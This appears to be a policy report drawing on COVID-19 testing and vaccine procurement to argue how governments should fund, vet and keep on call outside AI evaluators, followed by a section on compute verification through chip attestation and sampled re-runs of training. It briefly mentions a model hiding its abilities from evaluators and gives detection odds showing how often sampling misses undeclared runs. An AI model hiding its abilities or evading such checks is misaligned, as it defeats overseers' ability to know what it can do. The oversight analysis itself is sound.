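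Sharing a queue helps a great deal, but only if any of the four evaluators can take any job, and in AI they often can't. Requests also tend to cluster, because rival developers release models close together and a serious incident can make all of them want outside tests at once. If requests arrive faster than the evaluator can finish them, the formula no longer applies and the queue grows until the rush ends. An evaluator that receives two three-week jobs every three weeks will be twelve weeks behind after twelve weeks.

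To avoid this, somebody has to pay for capacity before knowing how much they will need, as governments did when they ordered vaccines in advance.

### The American test kits of February 2020

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, usually makes the country's first test for a new disease. In early 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must authorise such tests, expected the CDC's kit to meet initial demand. The FDA authorised the kit on 4 February, a day after receiving the complete application.

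Within a week, public laboratories began reporting that part of the kit didn't work. The FDA learned from the news media how little testing was going on, according to a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS), *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need for COVID-19 Testing* (2022). On 21 February the CDC told the FDA that only seven public health laboratories were using the kit. No other test had authorisation until 29 February.

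A second inquiry, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), examined how the CDC made the kit. The laboratory in charge researched respiratory viruses and had two or three scientists, a yearly budget of $200,000–300,000 and no procedures for manufacturing tests. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time.

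The laboratory also needed viral material to check that the kit worked. Outside manufacturers said they could not help for at least two weeks because they had other orders. Another CDC laboratory therefore made the viral material at the same time as the kit's ingredients, which it would normally avoid because one can contaminate the other. CDC scientists later concluded that contamination had spoiled part of the kit and that another part might have had a design flaw.

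The CDC sent out the test kits before finishing its quality checks. According to an internal CDC review obtained by NPR and described in KQED's *CDC Report*, laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and sent it anyway.

Other laboratories could have filled some of the gap sooner. American laboratories could ordinarily use tests they had developed without FDA authorisation, but in the emergency they needed it. Many did not know they could apply, and those that did had trouble getting virus samples to prove their tests worked. Of the 226 developers who told the inspector general they had looked for such material, 173 found it at least somewhat difficult to obtain.

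On 29 February the FDA began allowing qualified laboratories to start testing first and apply within 15 business days. Seven laboratories notified the FDA in the first week, and 245 had done so by 11 May. Of the first seven, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three others had problems with design or validation. The FDA later found design or validation problems in 82 of 125 applications for tests that laboratories had developed themselves. Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021) adds that the FDA helped many developers correct their tests, which it could do only because it still reviewed the tests after laboratories had begun using them.

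The CDC's own test became useful once other organisations could make it. The FDA had suggested bringing in contractors and pressed the CDC to let any laboratory use the contractors' kits. The HHS Office of Inspector General reports that more than a million tests were available in the first week of March and more than ten million in the third. It was reasonable for a public agency to design the first test, but it was a mistake to rely on one small laboratory to design, produce and check it, with no authorised alternative. If a public AI institute builds the only good test for a dangerous ability, it should train at least one other organisation to run the test before anyone urgently needs it.

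South Korea involved private companies much earlier. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there in 2015, the government created a fast approval route for emergency tests. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four known COVID-19 cases, officials met about 20 companies, asked them to develop tests and promised quick decisions. They approved the first company's test on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorised the CDC's kit, and a second company's on 12 February. Reuters reported that by mid-March South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people, while the United States, with over six times the population, had run about 60,000 tests.

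South Korea differed in more than early approval. It had recent experience of a similar disease, and a large outbreak in one city gave it samples and a reason to hurry. Its government still reviewed tests, but it had worked out how to do so quickly and had several suppliers in case one failed.

### Antibody tests sold before anyone checked them

The FDA went much further with antibody tests, which detect signs of past infection in the blood. On 16 March 2020 it let companies sell these tests without authorisation if they had validated the tests themselves, notified the agency and included certain information with the product. The FDA wanted to keep its reviewers free for tests that detect a current infection, and it expected antibody tests to be used mainly for research.

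The number of manufacturers that had notified the FDA rose from 37 at the end of March to 164 at the end of April, according to BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter*. *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021) describes an influx of tests with falsified data or false claims. Some sellers falsely claimed that the FDA had approved their test or that it could diagnose a current infection.

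Even a fairly good antibody test could mislead people while the disease was rare. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had it, and a test is right 95% of the time for both infected and uninfected people. About 48 of the people who had the disease will test positive, but so will about 48 who never had it, so half of the positive results are false. Someone who took a positive result as proof of immunity would have taken a considerable risk.

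In April the FDA arranged for the National Cancer Institute, a government research body, to test the products in its own laboratories. An FDA official told the inspector general that, as far as the agency knew, the US government had never formally tested such products and used the results in regulatory decisions. On 4 May, when it had reviewed only 12 of the tests on sale, the FDA began requiring commercial manufacturers to apply for authorisation. By November it had removed 167 tests from its list of permitted tests. Two-thirds of the applications for tests that the institute had evaluated by early 2021 lacked adequate performance data. Two of the FDA officials responsible for tests later admitted in a medical journal that the March policy had been flawed, as CNN's *FDA moved too fast to authorize coronavirus antibody tests* (2021) reports.

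The episode is strong evidence against relying on suppliers to validate their own products. A public laboratory found the bad tests by running the same checks on every test, but it started after they were on sale. If AI evaluators can begin work just by registering, someone should check their methods from the first day.

Reviewing everything in advance would have created a queue at the FDA instead. The staff who handled these applications normally dealt with about 100 a year, and in spring 2020 they received more than 100 a month. They considered every application, however poor, and one lead reviewer estimated that 80% needed revision. The FDA began only in May to prioritize tests that would add the most capacity or were already on sale, and to turn away incomplete applications.

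Inexperienced applicants took up much of the reviewers' time. Among the developers the inspector general surveyed, 20 of the 22 with experience of both ordinary and emergency FDA approval got their first COVID-19 test authorised, compared with 64 of the 159 with no experience. The FDA published templates showing applicants what to submit. Most found them helpful, but the FDA revised one template six times by the end of May, and some developers had to repeat experiments because the requirements had changed while they waited. Few AI evaluators have ever applied to a regulator, so an agency that plans to license them should expect many poor applications. It could at least publish a template and an order of priority before it starts accepting them.

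### Public money and shared validation in RADx

The United States was more successful with RADx (Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics), which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, launched in late April 2020 with $1.5 billion. In its largest part, companies developed and owned the tests, and NIH gave them money and technical help in stages. Experts first questioned each promising applicant for about a week. Those that passed got enough money to deal with the main technical risks over the next few weeks. NIH paid for clinical studies and factories only if that work went well.

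NIH announced its first seven large manufacturing contracts, worth about $249 million, three months after it launched RADx. In December the FDA authorised the first test that Americans could buy without a prescription and use entirely at home. Ellume, an Australian company that RADx had supported, made the test.

RADx also spared companies from building their own testing operations. An academic centre in Atlanta checked prototypes from many companies, and other university teams organised clinical studies. This especially helped small companies that had a promising device but no access to patients.

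In October 2021, when home tests were scarce, NIH and the FDA added the Independent Test Assessment Program. Some large manufacturers had tests on sale abroad but lacked the evidence the FDA required. The programme ran the laboratory and clinical studies for them and sent the data to the FDA. The FDA authorised the first two of these tests, from SD Biosensor and Siemens, before the end of the year.

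Under this arrangement the manufacturer supplied the product, the government paid for the evaluation, independent researchers ran it, and the FDA made the decision. The manufacturer could not choose a lenient evaluator, and the FDA did not have to spend weeks asking for missing data. So the government could speed up approval and still get independent evidence.

It is hard to say how much RADx sped up the growth of testing capacity overall, because NIH backed the most promising applicants and some of them would have succeeded without its help. RADx's checks also couldn't guarantee that every later batch would be good. In late 2021 Ellume recalled more than two million tests because a manufacturing fault was causing false positives. The assessment programme began 18 months after RADx itself, although the need for shared validation had been obvious since the antibody tests.

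Similarly, a public laboratory could try each private AI evaluator's new test method on the same set of models with planted flaws. The evaluator would keep its method, and the body that approves evaluators would get results it could compare.

### Immensa and the missing positives

Britain built a testing network on a huge scale. Its testing programme, NHS Test and Trace, worked with companies, universities and hospitals to open what were mostly new "Lighthouse" laboratories, and bought more capacity from private partners. At its peak the network could process over 580,000 PCR tests a day. (PCR tests look for the virus's genetic material and need a laboratory.)

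Immensa, one of the private partners, won a contract for surge testing in July 2021. From 2 September to 12 October, its laboratory in Wolverhampton processed about 417,000 tests using the wrong threshold for a positive result. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which had absorbed Test and Trace on 1 October, investigated its own and its predecessors' role in the errors. UKHSA's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation into the misreporting of PCR test results* estimates that about 39,000 results were wrongly reported as negative, down from a first estimate of 43,000.

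Health Business' *Errors at Wolverhampton testing lab led to incorrect reporting of PCR test results* puts the errors at about 10% of the laboratory's samples and 0.3% of all Test and Trace samples in the period. These percentages understate how poorly the laboratory performed, because it reported only about 9,000 positives and so seems to have missed roughly four in every five. People who should have isolated did not, and UKHSA thought the mistakes could have led to as many as 55,000 more infections (Pharmacy Business, *UKHSA says mistakes at Covid testing lab may have led to deaths*) and perhaps 20 deaths. These estimates come from comparing the worst-affected areas with similar areas elsewhere, so they depend on how well the areas were matched.

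Immensa's laboratory did not have accreditation from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, although its contract required this. Test and Trace had decided early in the pandemic that new laboratories could not wait for accreditation, which was sensible in the spring of 2020. Bidders instead had to say they were willing to seek it. More than a year later this was still the practice, and Test and Trace had no process for checking whether the winning bidders sought accreditation.

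Immensa had applied to UKAS for approval, but for the tests it sold privately. In the summer of 2021 it changed the application to cover a different machine from the one that later produced the wrong results, so UKAS's approval would not have covered those results. An agency that approves AI evaluators for particular methods should therefore also check that the evaluators are using those methods.

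Test and Trace staff checked laboratories against 34 criteria in place of accreditation, mostly by reading documents the laboratories sent them. Immensa's Wolverhampton laboratory began work under an earlier contract before staff had finished this audit, and the audit was still unfinished when that contract ended. Staff completed it in August 2021 without visiting the site. The audit form listed a certificate for making medical devices, which UKAS says is not evidence that a laboratory can test patients' samples competently.

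The Royal College of Pathologists (2022) said the affair proved the importance of accredited laboratories. Accreditation would probably have helped, because an assessor might have noticed weak quality control. But a laboratory can still set a threshold wrongly a month after passing an inspection. UKHSA concluded that no single change to the contracts or monitoring would certainly have prevented the error.

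Better monitoring would at least have caught the problem sooner. Ten days before testing began, Immensa and Test and Trace amended their contract so that its performance indicators covered little more than speed and capacity. A daily report included the share of tests that came back positive, which was below 1% on most days at Immensa. UKHSA later calculated that it should have been about 12%. The staff who compiled the report weren't monitoring the share of positive tests, because it varied with where a laboratory's samples came from.

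Welsh officials had also questioned the Wolverhampton laboratory's results in February 2021, when unusually many were positive. They sent a detailed follow-up in April that apparently got no reply. In September, people across south-west England were testing positive at home and then negative by PCR. Local staff twice pointed to the laboratory, but the officials looking into the problem assumed that the home tests were wrong.

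Test and Trace could have exposed the errors in the first week by sending a random 100 of Immensa's negative samples to another laboratory. About ten would have come back positive, and the re-check would have cost a tiny fraction of what 417,000 tests cost. From October 2021, new providers had to have accreditation before starting work, and UKHSA (2022) describes further changes meant to detect such errors earlier. Re-checks of AI evaluators hired in a hurry should likewise start with their first jobs.

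### Where the comparison with AI fails

Officials could discover Immensa's mistake because a sample either contains the virus or doesn't. Laboratories can also make samples with a known answer by adding inactivated virus to a clean specimen, and the FDA accepted such samples when real ones were scarce. Evaluators of an AI model often have no known answer to check their results against, unless somebody has planted a flaw in the model. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model is hiding its abilities, sending it to a third may only produce another opinion.

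COVID-19 laboratories also handled so many samples that errors showed up in their totals. A laboratory reporting 1% positives would stand out if its neighbours reported 12%. An AI evaluator might test five advanced models in a year and find one dangerous, and nobody could tell from those figures whether the evaluator was too lenient.

AI evaluation also differs from COVID-19 testing because an AI developer has a stake in the result and controls access to the model. A patient who gives a sample usually wants the right answer and has no stake in the laboratory's business. No test manufacturer controlled access to the virus, and even when the government was evaluating a company's antibody test, it could use blood samples that the company did not control.

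Samples are also easy to move. Under Immensa's earlier contract, British samples went to its parent company's laboratory in Italy. When UKHSA suspended the Wolverhampton laboratory, it sent the samples elsewhere and said that test availability was unaffected. An AI developer, by contrast, will not send an unreleased model to whichever evaluator is free. Arranging access for a replacement evaluator could easily take longer than the three-week test.

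AI evaluation is easier in a few respects. A developer can let several evaluators test the same model at once, and a model does not deteriorate as a swab does. Nobody could book laboratories in advance for a new virus, but AI developers know months ahead when they are likely to finish a large training run. They could give evaluators notice, which would make demand less random and shorten the queue.

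In CLP's *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing*, the FDA's test officials recommend an international plan for sharing patient samples as soon as a new threat appears. The equivalent for AI would be agreeing in advance what access vetted evaluators will get if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The evaluators would need to test that access on an older model beforehand, because a failed connection on the first day could use up much of their three weeks.

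## How governments buy capacity in an emergency

When the CDC asked outside manufacturers for help with its test kit in early 2020, the manufacturers had other customers to serve first. A government can avoid this by paying for capacity in advance. Otherwise it has to outbid the other customers or use the law to make manufacturers serve it first. These methods differ in who loses money if the capacity doesn't work.

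### Six ways to buy

| Instrument | What the government pays for | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for effort | The supplier's costs as it works, whatever the outcome | The government |
| Promising to buy a result | A finished product that meets agreed requirements | The supplier and its investors |
| At-risk purchase | Capacity or a product, before anyone knows that it works | The government |
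| Standby contract | The right to use staff, space or machines at short notice | The government, unless the fee depends on proof of readiness |
| Flexible agreement | Whatever the two sides negotiate, outside most procurement rules | Depends on the terms |
| Compulsory priority order | An ordinary purchase that the supplier must fill first | Depends on the contract, but other customers bear the delay |

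The US government paid for effort with one COVID-19 vaccine and for a result with another. It gave Moderna, which had never sold a product, close to $1 billion for development and trials, and would have lost the money if the vaccine had failed. Pfizer took no US money for development. In July 2020 the government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if the FDA authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. The FDA authorised both vaccines in December, a week apart. Pfizer could afford to wait for its money, but a small AI evaluator probably couldn't, so a government that paid only for results would mostly attract large firms.

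American officials often use flexible contracts called "other transaction agreements". They are quicker to negotiate than ordinary contracts and suit firms that have never sold to a government. But officials may give up standard protections, such as detailed evidence of the supplier's costs or rights to publicly funded inventions.

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can give an order a priority rating, which obliges the supplier to fill it before its other orders. FDAnews reported that one vaccine plant had waited four to 12 weeks for materials that normally shipped within one week, and that officials had prioritised 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies by December 2020. Priority orders shift the delay to other customers. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for an eye disease that can threaten sight, because vaccine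 orders had taken the drug's place at the factory Horizon used.

### When to order before you know

Suppose a government wants a new cyber range for testing AI models. The range costs $40 million and has a 40% chance of working. It would be ready six months sooner if the government ordered it now instead of waiting until a prototype works. Each month without it costs the public $12 million.

- If the range works, the six months saved are worth $72 million. At a 40% chance, the expected gain is $28.8 million.
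- If it fails, the government loses $40 million that it would have kept by waiting. At a 60% chance, the expected waste is $24 million.

The $40 million price is wasted only if the range fails, because a government that waited would still pay it for a range that worked. So ordering now is better by $4.8 million on average, even though the range will probably fail. The margin is thin enough that if the chance of success were 35%, the government should wait, because the expected waste of $26 million would exceed the expected gain of $25.2 million.

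Ordering from four independent suppliers with the same odds gives an 87% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.6⁴). Each additional supplier adds to the total cost but raises the chance of success by less than the one before. The table assumes that one working range is enough, that a failed one is worthless, and that the government can still buy from any remaining supplier six months later.

| Suppliers ordered now | Chance that at least one works | Expected gain from time saved | Expected extra cost compared with waiting | Monthly cost of delay at which the last supplier is worth adding |
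|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $28.8 million | $24.0 million | $10 million |
| 2 | 64% | $46.1 million | $54.4 million | $21 million |
| 3 | 78% | $56.4 million | $88.6 million | $40 million |
| 4 | 87% | $62.7 million | $125.2 million | $70 million |

If a month of delay costs $12 million, the government should order from only one supplier. It should order from all four only if a month of delay costs about $70 million or more and the suppliers' risks of failure are unrelated. If all four ranges need the same developer's permission to connect to its model, one refusal makes all of them useless.

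### The value of early vaccine capacity

In the pandemic, delay was so expensive that backing many suppliers made sense. *Market Design to Accelerate COVID-19 Vaccine Supply* (2021), by the economists Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, estimated that the capacity to vaccinate three billion people a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world. That is $5,800 per course (the doses one person needs), while governments were paying roughly $6 to $40. Capacity for another billion courses a year would still have been worth $576 to $989 per course.

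Companies would not build enough vaccine factories on their own because they pay the full cost of a factory but, at the price vaccines sell for, receive a tiny share of the benefit. The estimated value of a course depends on forecasts of the deaths and economic losses that vaccines would prevent, but even if it were ten times too high, the average course would be worth far more than its price.

*Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), a companion paper by Ahuja and colleagues, concluded that a buyer in a hurry should pay for factories directly and bear most of the risk of failure, while still giving companies some reward for speed. A government that orders only doses may wait a long time, because a company can fill a large order slowly from a small factory. Similarly, a government that contracts for twenty AI evaluations may not know how many teams could start next Monday.

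No comparable estimate exists of what a month's delay in AI evaluation costs. A developer that waits for the results loses sales, but if it releases the model anyway, the public bears the risk of a model that nobody outside the company has tested. Lost sales are much easier to put in dollars, but a government that counted only those would buy capacity mainly to help developers launch sooner.

### Operation Warp Speed

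The US vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, used all six instruments. By March 2021 the health and defence departments had committed at least $20 billion, mostly to six vaccine companies, according to *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Awards up to June 2020 generally paid for development, and those in the second half of the year for manufacturing or doses. By April 2021 the government had bought 1.2 billion doses for a country of about 330 million people.

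Officials chose vaccines that stimulate the immune system in different ways, so that if one approach failed scientifically, the others might still work, as GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes. The US FDA had authorised three of the six vaccines by the end of March 2021. It authorised Novavax's in July 2022 and never authorised the ones from AstraZeneca and Sanofi. A government that had picked two of the six at random would have had a one-in-five chance of having no authorised vaccine by the end of March 2021.

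The time the money saved is harder to estimate. Pfizer's vaccine was the first to win authorisation, and decades of earlier research had made both it and Moderna's possible. But federal orders let companies manufacture doses before their trials finished, which few would have done on the same scale with only their own money.

### Emergent and the plant that was not ready

Warp Speed's most notorious failure was a standby contract with Emergent BioSolutions, a Maryland company. Emergent had held a federal contract since 2012 to keep a factory in Baltimore available for a health emergency, and in May 2020 the health department agreed to reserve and expand the factory's capacity. *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, gives the contract's terms. This memo by Democratic congressional staff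 is a partisan account of a Trump administration contract, but it relies heavily on contracts, inspection reports and the company's own words.

The government paid Emergent about $27 million a month to reserve its facilities. Reservation fees made up $542 million of a $651 million contract. The fee counted towards the manufacturing bill if the government used the capacity; otherwise, that month's capacity lapsed and Emergent kept the money. Emergent's finance chief told investors that the reservation itself involved minimal costs.

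The contract required Emergent to keep its facilities ready, but the government paid the fee without first checking that they were ready. In June 2020 a Warp Speed adviser warned that the Baltimore plant's staffing plans seemed inadequate and that its workers needed extensive training. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, audited the plant and judged its strategy against virus contamination deficient. Robert Kadlec, a senior health official, still asked for a priority rating for the contract in August. Emergent had paid him at least $360,000 as a consultant before he joined the government. Few other American plants were available, so his past work doesn't prove favouritism, but someone without that history should have made the decision.

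In early 2021 the plant contaminated up to 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Production stopped in April at the FDA's request. The government kept paying reservation fees, but after it learned of the contamination it withheld $18.5 million of the $27 million due each month. AP's *House panel alleges cover-up by contract vaccine maker* reports that Emergent received $330 million in total before the government ended the contract later that year. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) counted 525 million doses wasted by August 2022, including 135 million made after August 2021, when the company had already had months to fix the problems.

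Emergent told the FDA that the plant had "operated at full capacity for the first time", which had strained its equipment. So the government had paid for years to keep a plant on standby without testing it at full load. Full-scale practice runs would have been expensive, but officials probably had no other way to know whether they were getting what they paid for. Warp Speed's other suppliers kept the failure from stopping the American vaccination campaign.

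### Britain's priority lane

In spring 2020 British hospitals were running short of masks, gowns and other protective equipment, and thousands of companies offered to supply it. The government set up a high-priority lane for offers passed on by ministers, members of Parliament, senior health staff and other officials. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits British public spending, reported in November 2020 that 47 of the 493 suppliers in the lane (about one in ten) won contracts, compared with 104 of the 14,892 suppliers outside it (fewer than one in a hundred).

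The difference doesn't measure favouritism exactly, because some referrals were probably more credible than the average offer. But officials didn't always record who made a referral, so nobody could check this properly afterwards. The campaign groups Good Law Project and EveryDoctor sued the government, and in January 2022 the High Court ruled that operating the lane had broken the duty to treat suppliers equally. Offers in the lane got earlier attention, whether or not there was good reason to hurry them. The judge also found that PestFix and Ayanda, the two suppliers at the centre of that part of the case, would very likely have won contracts anyway.

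Buying in haste was expensive even without the lane. The NAO found that the government spent £12.5 billion on protective equipment between February and July 2020 that would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices. The health department later wrote down the value of equipment it had bought in the 2020–21 financial year by £8.7 billion. More than half of this reflected a fall in market prices from their peak, and most of the rest was for items that were defective, surplus or unsuitable for the health service.

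Legal remedies came late. PPE Medpro, which had come through the lane, supplied 25 million surgical gowns. In October 2025 the High Court ordered it to repay about £122 million because it had not shown that the gowns were sterile. The company had begun to enter administration, a form of insolvency, the day before. A contract can make the supplier liable for failure, but the government still bears the loss if the supplier has no money left.

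### Ventilators that Britain did not need

Britain's ventilator programme was better organised. The health department bought existing machines abroad, while the Cabinet Office asked British manufacturers to make more. The Cabinet Office backed several designs at once, paid for parts and factory space before regulators had approved them, and dropped most of the new designs before mass production. Most of the machines it received were existing models or adaptations of them.

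In September 2020, the NAO put the cost of the two efforts at about £569 million. The government had wanted 30,000 ventilators available by the end of June and reached that number in early August, months after the first peak of infections. Hospitals had enough ventilators throughout the first wave, so most of the new machines went into reserve.

This doesn't make the programme a mistake, because forecasts in March 2020 suggested that hospitals might need far more ventilators than they had, and patients without one could have died. The NAO accepted that officials put speed before cost and found that they had made some effort to control spending. Dropping weak designs early was probably the best part of the programme, because a government that backs several suppliers saves a lot of money if it can stop paying the failures before they build anything. For AI, officials could pay three teams to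 draft a new cyber test, then try the drafts on an older model and pay to finish only those that worked.

### Keeping evaluators on call

A standby contract for AI evaluators could avoid Emergent's main fault by tying part of the fee to drills. For example, a government might pay $500,000 a year to reserve half the time of an evaluation team that costs $1 million a year. It would pay $300,000 of that in monthly instalments. The team would earn the other $200,000 by passing two unannounced drills a year, in which it would have to begin work within two days on an older model with planted flaws. In quiet months the team could write shared tests, provided it could stop at once. In a real emergency, the fee would count towards the bill.

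One team isn't enough, because it may have a conflict of interest or be busy with another test. If each team has an 80% chance of being able to start on the day, two teams give a 96% chance that at least one can, and three give over 99%. The second team is probably worth its $500,000 a year, but the third adds only about three percentage points.

British experience suggests that officials should publish, before an emergency, the criteria for giving some evaluators priority. When they hire more evaluators during the emergency, they should record who recommended each one and why, and keep some power to refuse payment. Flexible agreements would help small evaluators that have never dealt with a government, but the government should keep the right to reuse the tests it pays for and to see who owns the evaluator.

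Buying capacity quickly doesn't help if the developer is slow to grant access. A priority order under the Defense Production Act could put the government ahead of a cloud company's other customers, but the act probably would not let officials force a developer to open an unreleased model to outsiders. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the act to make a much smaller demand, that developers report the results of their own safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

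A contract signed in advance is more promising. It would specify the test result that triggers access, the level of access and a deadline, such as two working days. It would also delay the release by one day for each day the developer was late in giving access, so the evaluator would not lose testing time. At present a late start usually shortens the test, as SecureBio found with OpenAI's Astra model.

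### Emergency money for spy agencies' chips

In May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for the computing power American intelligence agencies need for the latest AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report based on unnamed officials, says Congress still had to approve the money. The administration was also moving $800 million, more than 70 times CAISI's yearly budget, from other purposes to buy capacity sooner.

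The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had trouble testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT because their classified networks lacked the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips those versions required. A White House spokesman dismissed the report as "selectively sourced, unverified claims" and would not discuss the shortage.

It is unclear whether Congress has provided the $9 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) reports that the administration asked in June for $67.1 billion in extra defence money, including $12.1 billion for "Other Classified Programs". That $12.1 billion may or may not include money for the chips.

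The agencies would face a significant delay even with immediate funding, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Classified data centres are physically separate from ordinary ones and have stricter security, and the new chips need liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity. If a public institute wants to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons on secure government machines, somebody has to order those machines long before the model exists. This is an at-risk purchase, because nobody can be sure which chips the model will need.

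### OpenAI's proposal for a compute reserve

Four days after the Times published its report, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to the leaders of Congress to ask for a lasting solution. Lehane (2026) proposes "strategic compute", a supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff that the government would control and keep ready. He compares it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the crude oil the United States stores in case of shortages. His main example is Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos National Laboratory already had and so could use to run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research.

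OpenAI would benefit from such a reserve, because the government would need advanced models to run on it and OpenAI sells them. The company was already selling reserved capacity to businesses through a programme called Guaranteed Capacity, launched a week before the letter. Customers commit to one, two or three years and get larger discounts for longer terms (Quartz, 2026). Government officials had described the shortage to the Times, so there is evidence for it from outside the company. OpenAI's commercial interest is still a reason to let someone else decide how large the reserve should be, and to insist that it can run any developer's models.

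Crude oil keeps for decades underground, but an idle reserve of chips loses much of its value because Nvidia typically releases a better chip every year. This weakens the comparison with oil. Lehane concedes that there are differences and asks for "refreshable" compute, which means that the government would have to keep buying new chips.

The government could cut its costs by renting the chips out between tests and recalling them when needed. Suppose it rents 1,000 chips for a year at $3 an hour each, which costs about $26 million, and uses them for four three-week tests. It could rent them to researchers for the other 40 weeks at $2 an hour each, on condition that the researchers stop within a day if asked. The discount would compensate researchers for the risk of interruption, and the rent would bring in about $13 million, roughly half of what the government spent.

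Lehane's letter is about running models for national security and does not mention setting compute aside for outside evaluators. If evaluators and government defenders shared the reserve, both could need it on the same day. For example, if a model showed alarming hacking skills, evaluators would need compute to test it and defenders would need compute to protect government networks. Officials would have to guarantee evaluators a minimum share in advance, because the defenders would almost certainly get priority in a crisis.

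### Do standby contracts lock in incumbents?

Critics worry that standby contracts protect whoever wins the first one. A government that needs ready capacity chooses a firm that already has staff and equipment. The fee then lets that firm keep both, while its rivals depend on ordinary work. When the contract comes up for renewal, the firm has the best record and may be the only serious candidate. Emergent had held its readiness contract for eight years when the pandemic began. In AI, METR could benefit similarly, because it already works with the largest developers and few others can do the same work.

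A government without reserves can also become dependent on one supplier. The intelligence agencies' chip shortage made them rely on Anthropic's Mythos model, which could run on older chips. The White House let the NSA keep using it even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a threat to its supply chain. With newer chips, the agencies would have had more models to choose from.

Standby fees can also help newcomers, because small evaluators lack steady income more than anything else. A government could reserve one standby contract in four for a team that has never held one, and test that team in the same drills as the others. These reserved contracts would be the only part of the budget that produces more evaluators. The government would sometimes be paying a weaker team, but it would lose little if stronger teams were also on call.

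Shorter contracts make it easier to replace a supplier, but they raise the price, since a firm that may lose the work after a year will not hire permanent staff for it. Two or three years is probably a fair compromise for contracts that supply staff. Compute suppliers are harder to replace. The intelligence agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon has announced $50 billion of investment in its government services. Once those data centres exist, a rival would have to build its own before it could compete. The government will have the most bargaining power before construction starts, so it should secure the right to run other companies' models there, and to admit evaluators whom Amazon did not choose, before then.

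## Who should build, certify and run compute verification

Governments are buying their own data centres, and they will also want to know what happens inside those they don't own. Compute verification is meant to provide that information. No country or company runs such a system yet, so the evidence about who should build, certify and run one comes from research designs and nuclear arms control.

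### What would be checked, and for whom

The verifier (whoever does the checking) might want to know where AI chips are, how large a training run was, or what kind of work the chips are doing, such as training a new model or running a finished one for customers. Chip location comes first, because nobody can check how unknown chips are used.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, ASML alone makes the machines that print them, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Officials could count new chips as they leave a few factories. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million existing chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the data centres for only about 15%.

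How much proof a verifier needs depends on who it is. A domestic regulator can fine a company for a false declaration and get a warrant to enter its buildings, so it can rely largely on company records and ordinary meters. Rival companies can enforce contracts in court, but don't want to show each other how they train models. Fist and colleagues suggest that companies could, for example, agree not to train on dangerous virology data and confirm compliance without revealing the rest of their data.

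Rival states have no common police force, and their spy agencies are good at tampering with electronics, so a power meter that satisfies a regulator might do little to reassure a rival state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agreement under which states would test whether powerful models can help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing those models widely. Each state would have to show that its declared work was as described, that its known data centres did no other work, and that it had no hidden data centres.

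### How the main methods work

A chip can report on itself if it holds a secret digital key. The verifier sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay gives an upper limit on its distance. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip could also sign a log of the code it ran, which would help show what kind of work it did.

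Re-running a sample of the declared work is a way to check a training run's size and content:

1. The data centre's operator divides its record of the run into segments and saves the model's state at the start and end of each.
2. It gives the verifier a hash of each saved state. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the data changes, but doesn't reveal the data.
3. The verifier picks some segments at random.
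4. A secure computer cluster repeats those segments from their saved starting points and compares the results with the declared ones.
5. The verifier adds up the chip time that the declared work needed and compares it with the time available. A large gap would leave room for an undeclared run.

The verifier can check a small sample if a violation would fill many segments. If it checks 1% of segments, each undeclared segment has a 99% chance of being missed. If a violation fills 300 segments, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier catches at least one about 95% of the time.

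| Undeclared segments | Chance of catching at least one by checking 1% | By checking 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99% |

These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If it did so only half the time, a 1% check would have about a 78% chance of catching at least one of the 300. Re-runs can be ambiguous because AI chips don't always produce exactly the same numbers twice, so the verifier has to allow small differences.

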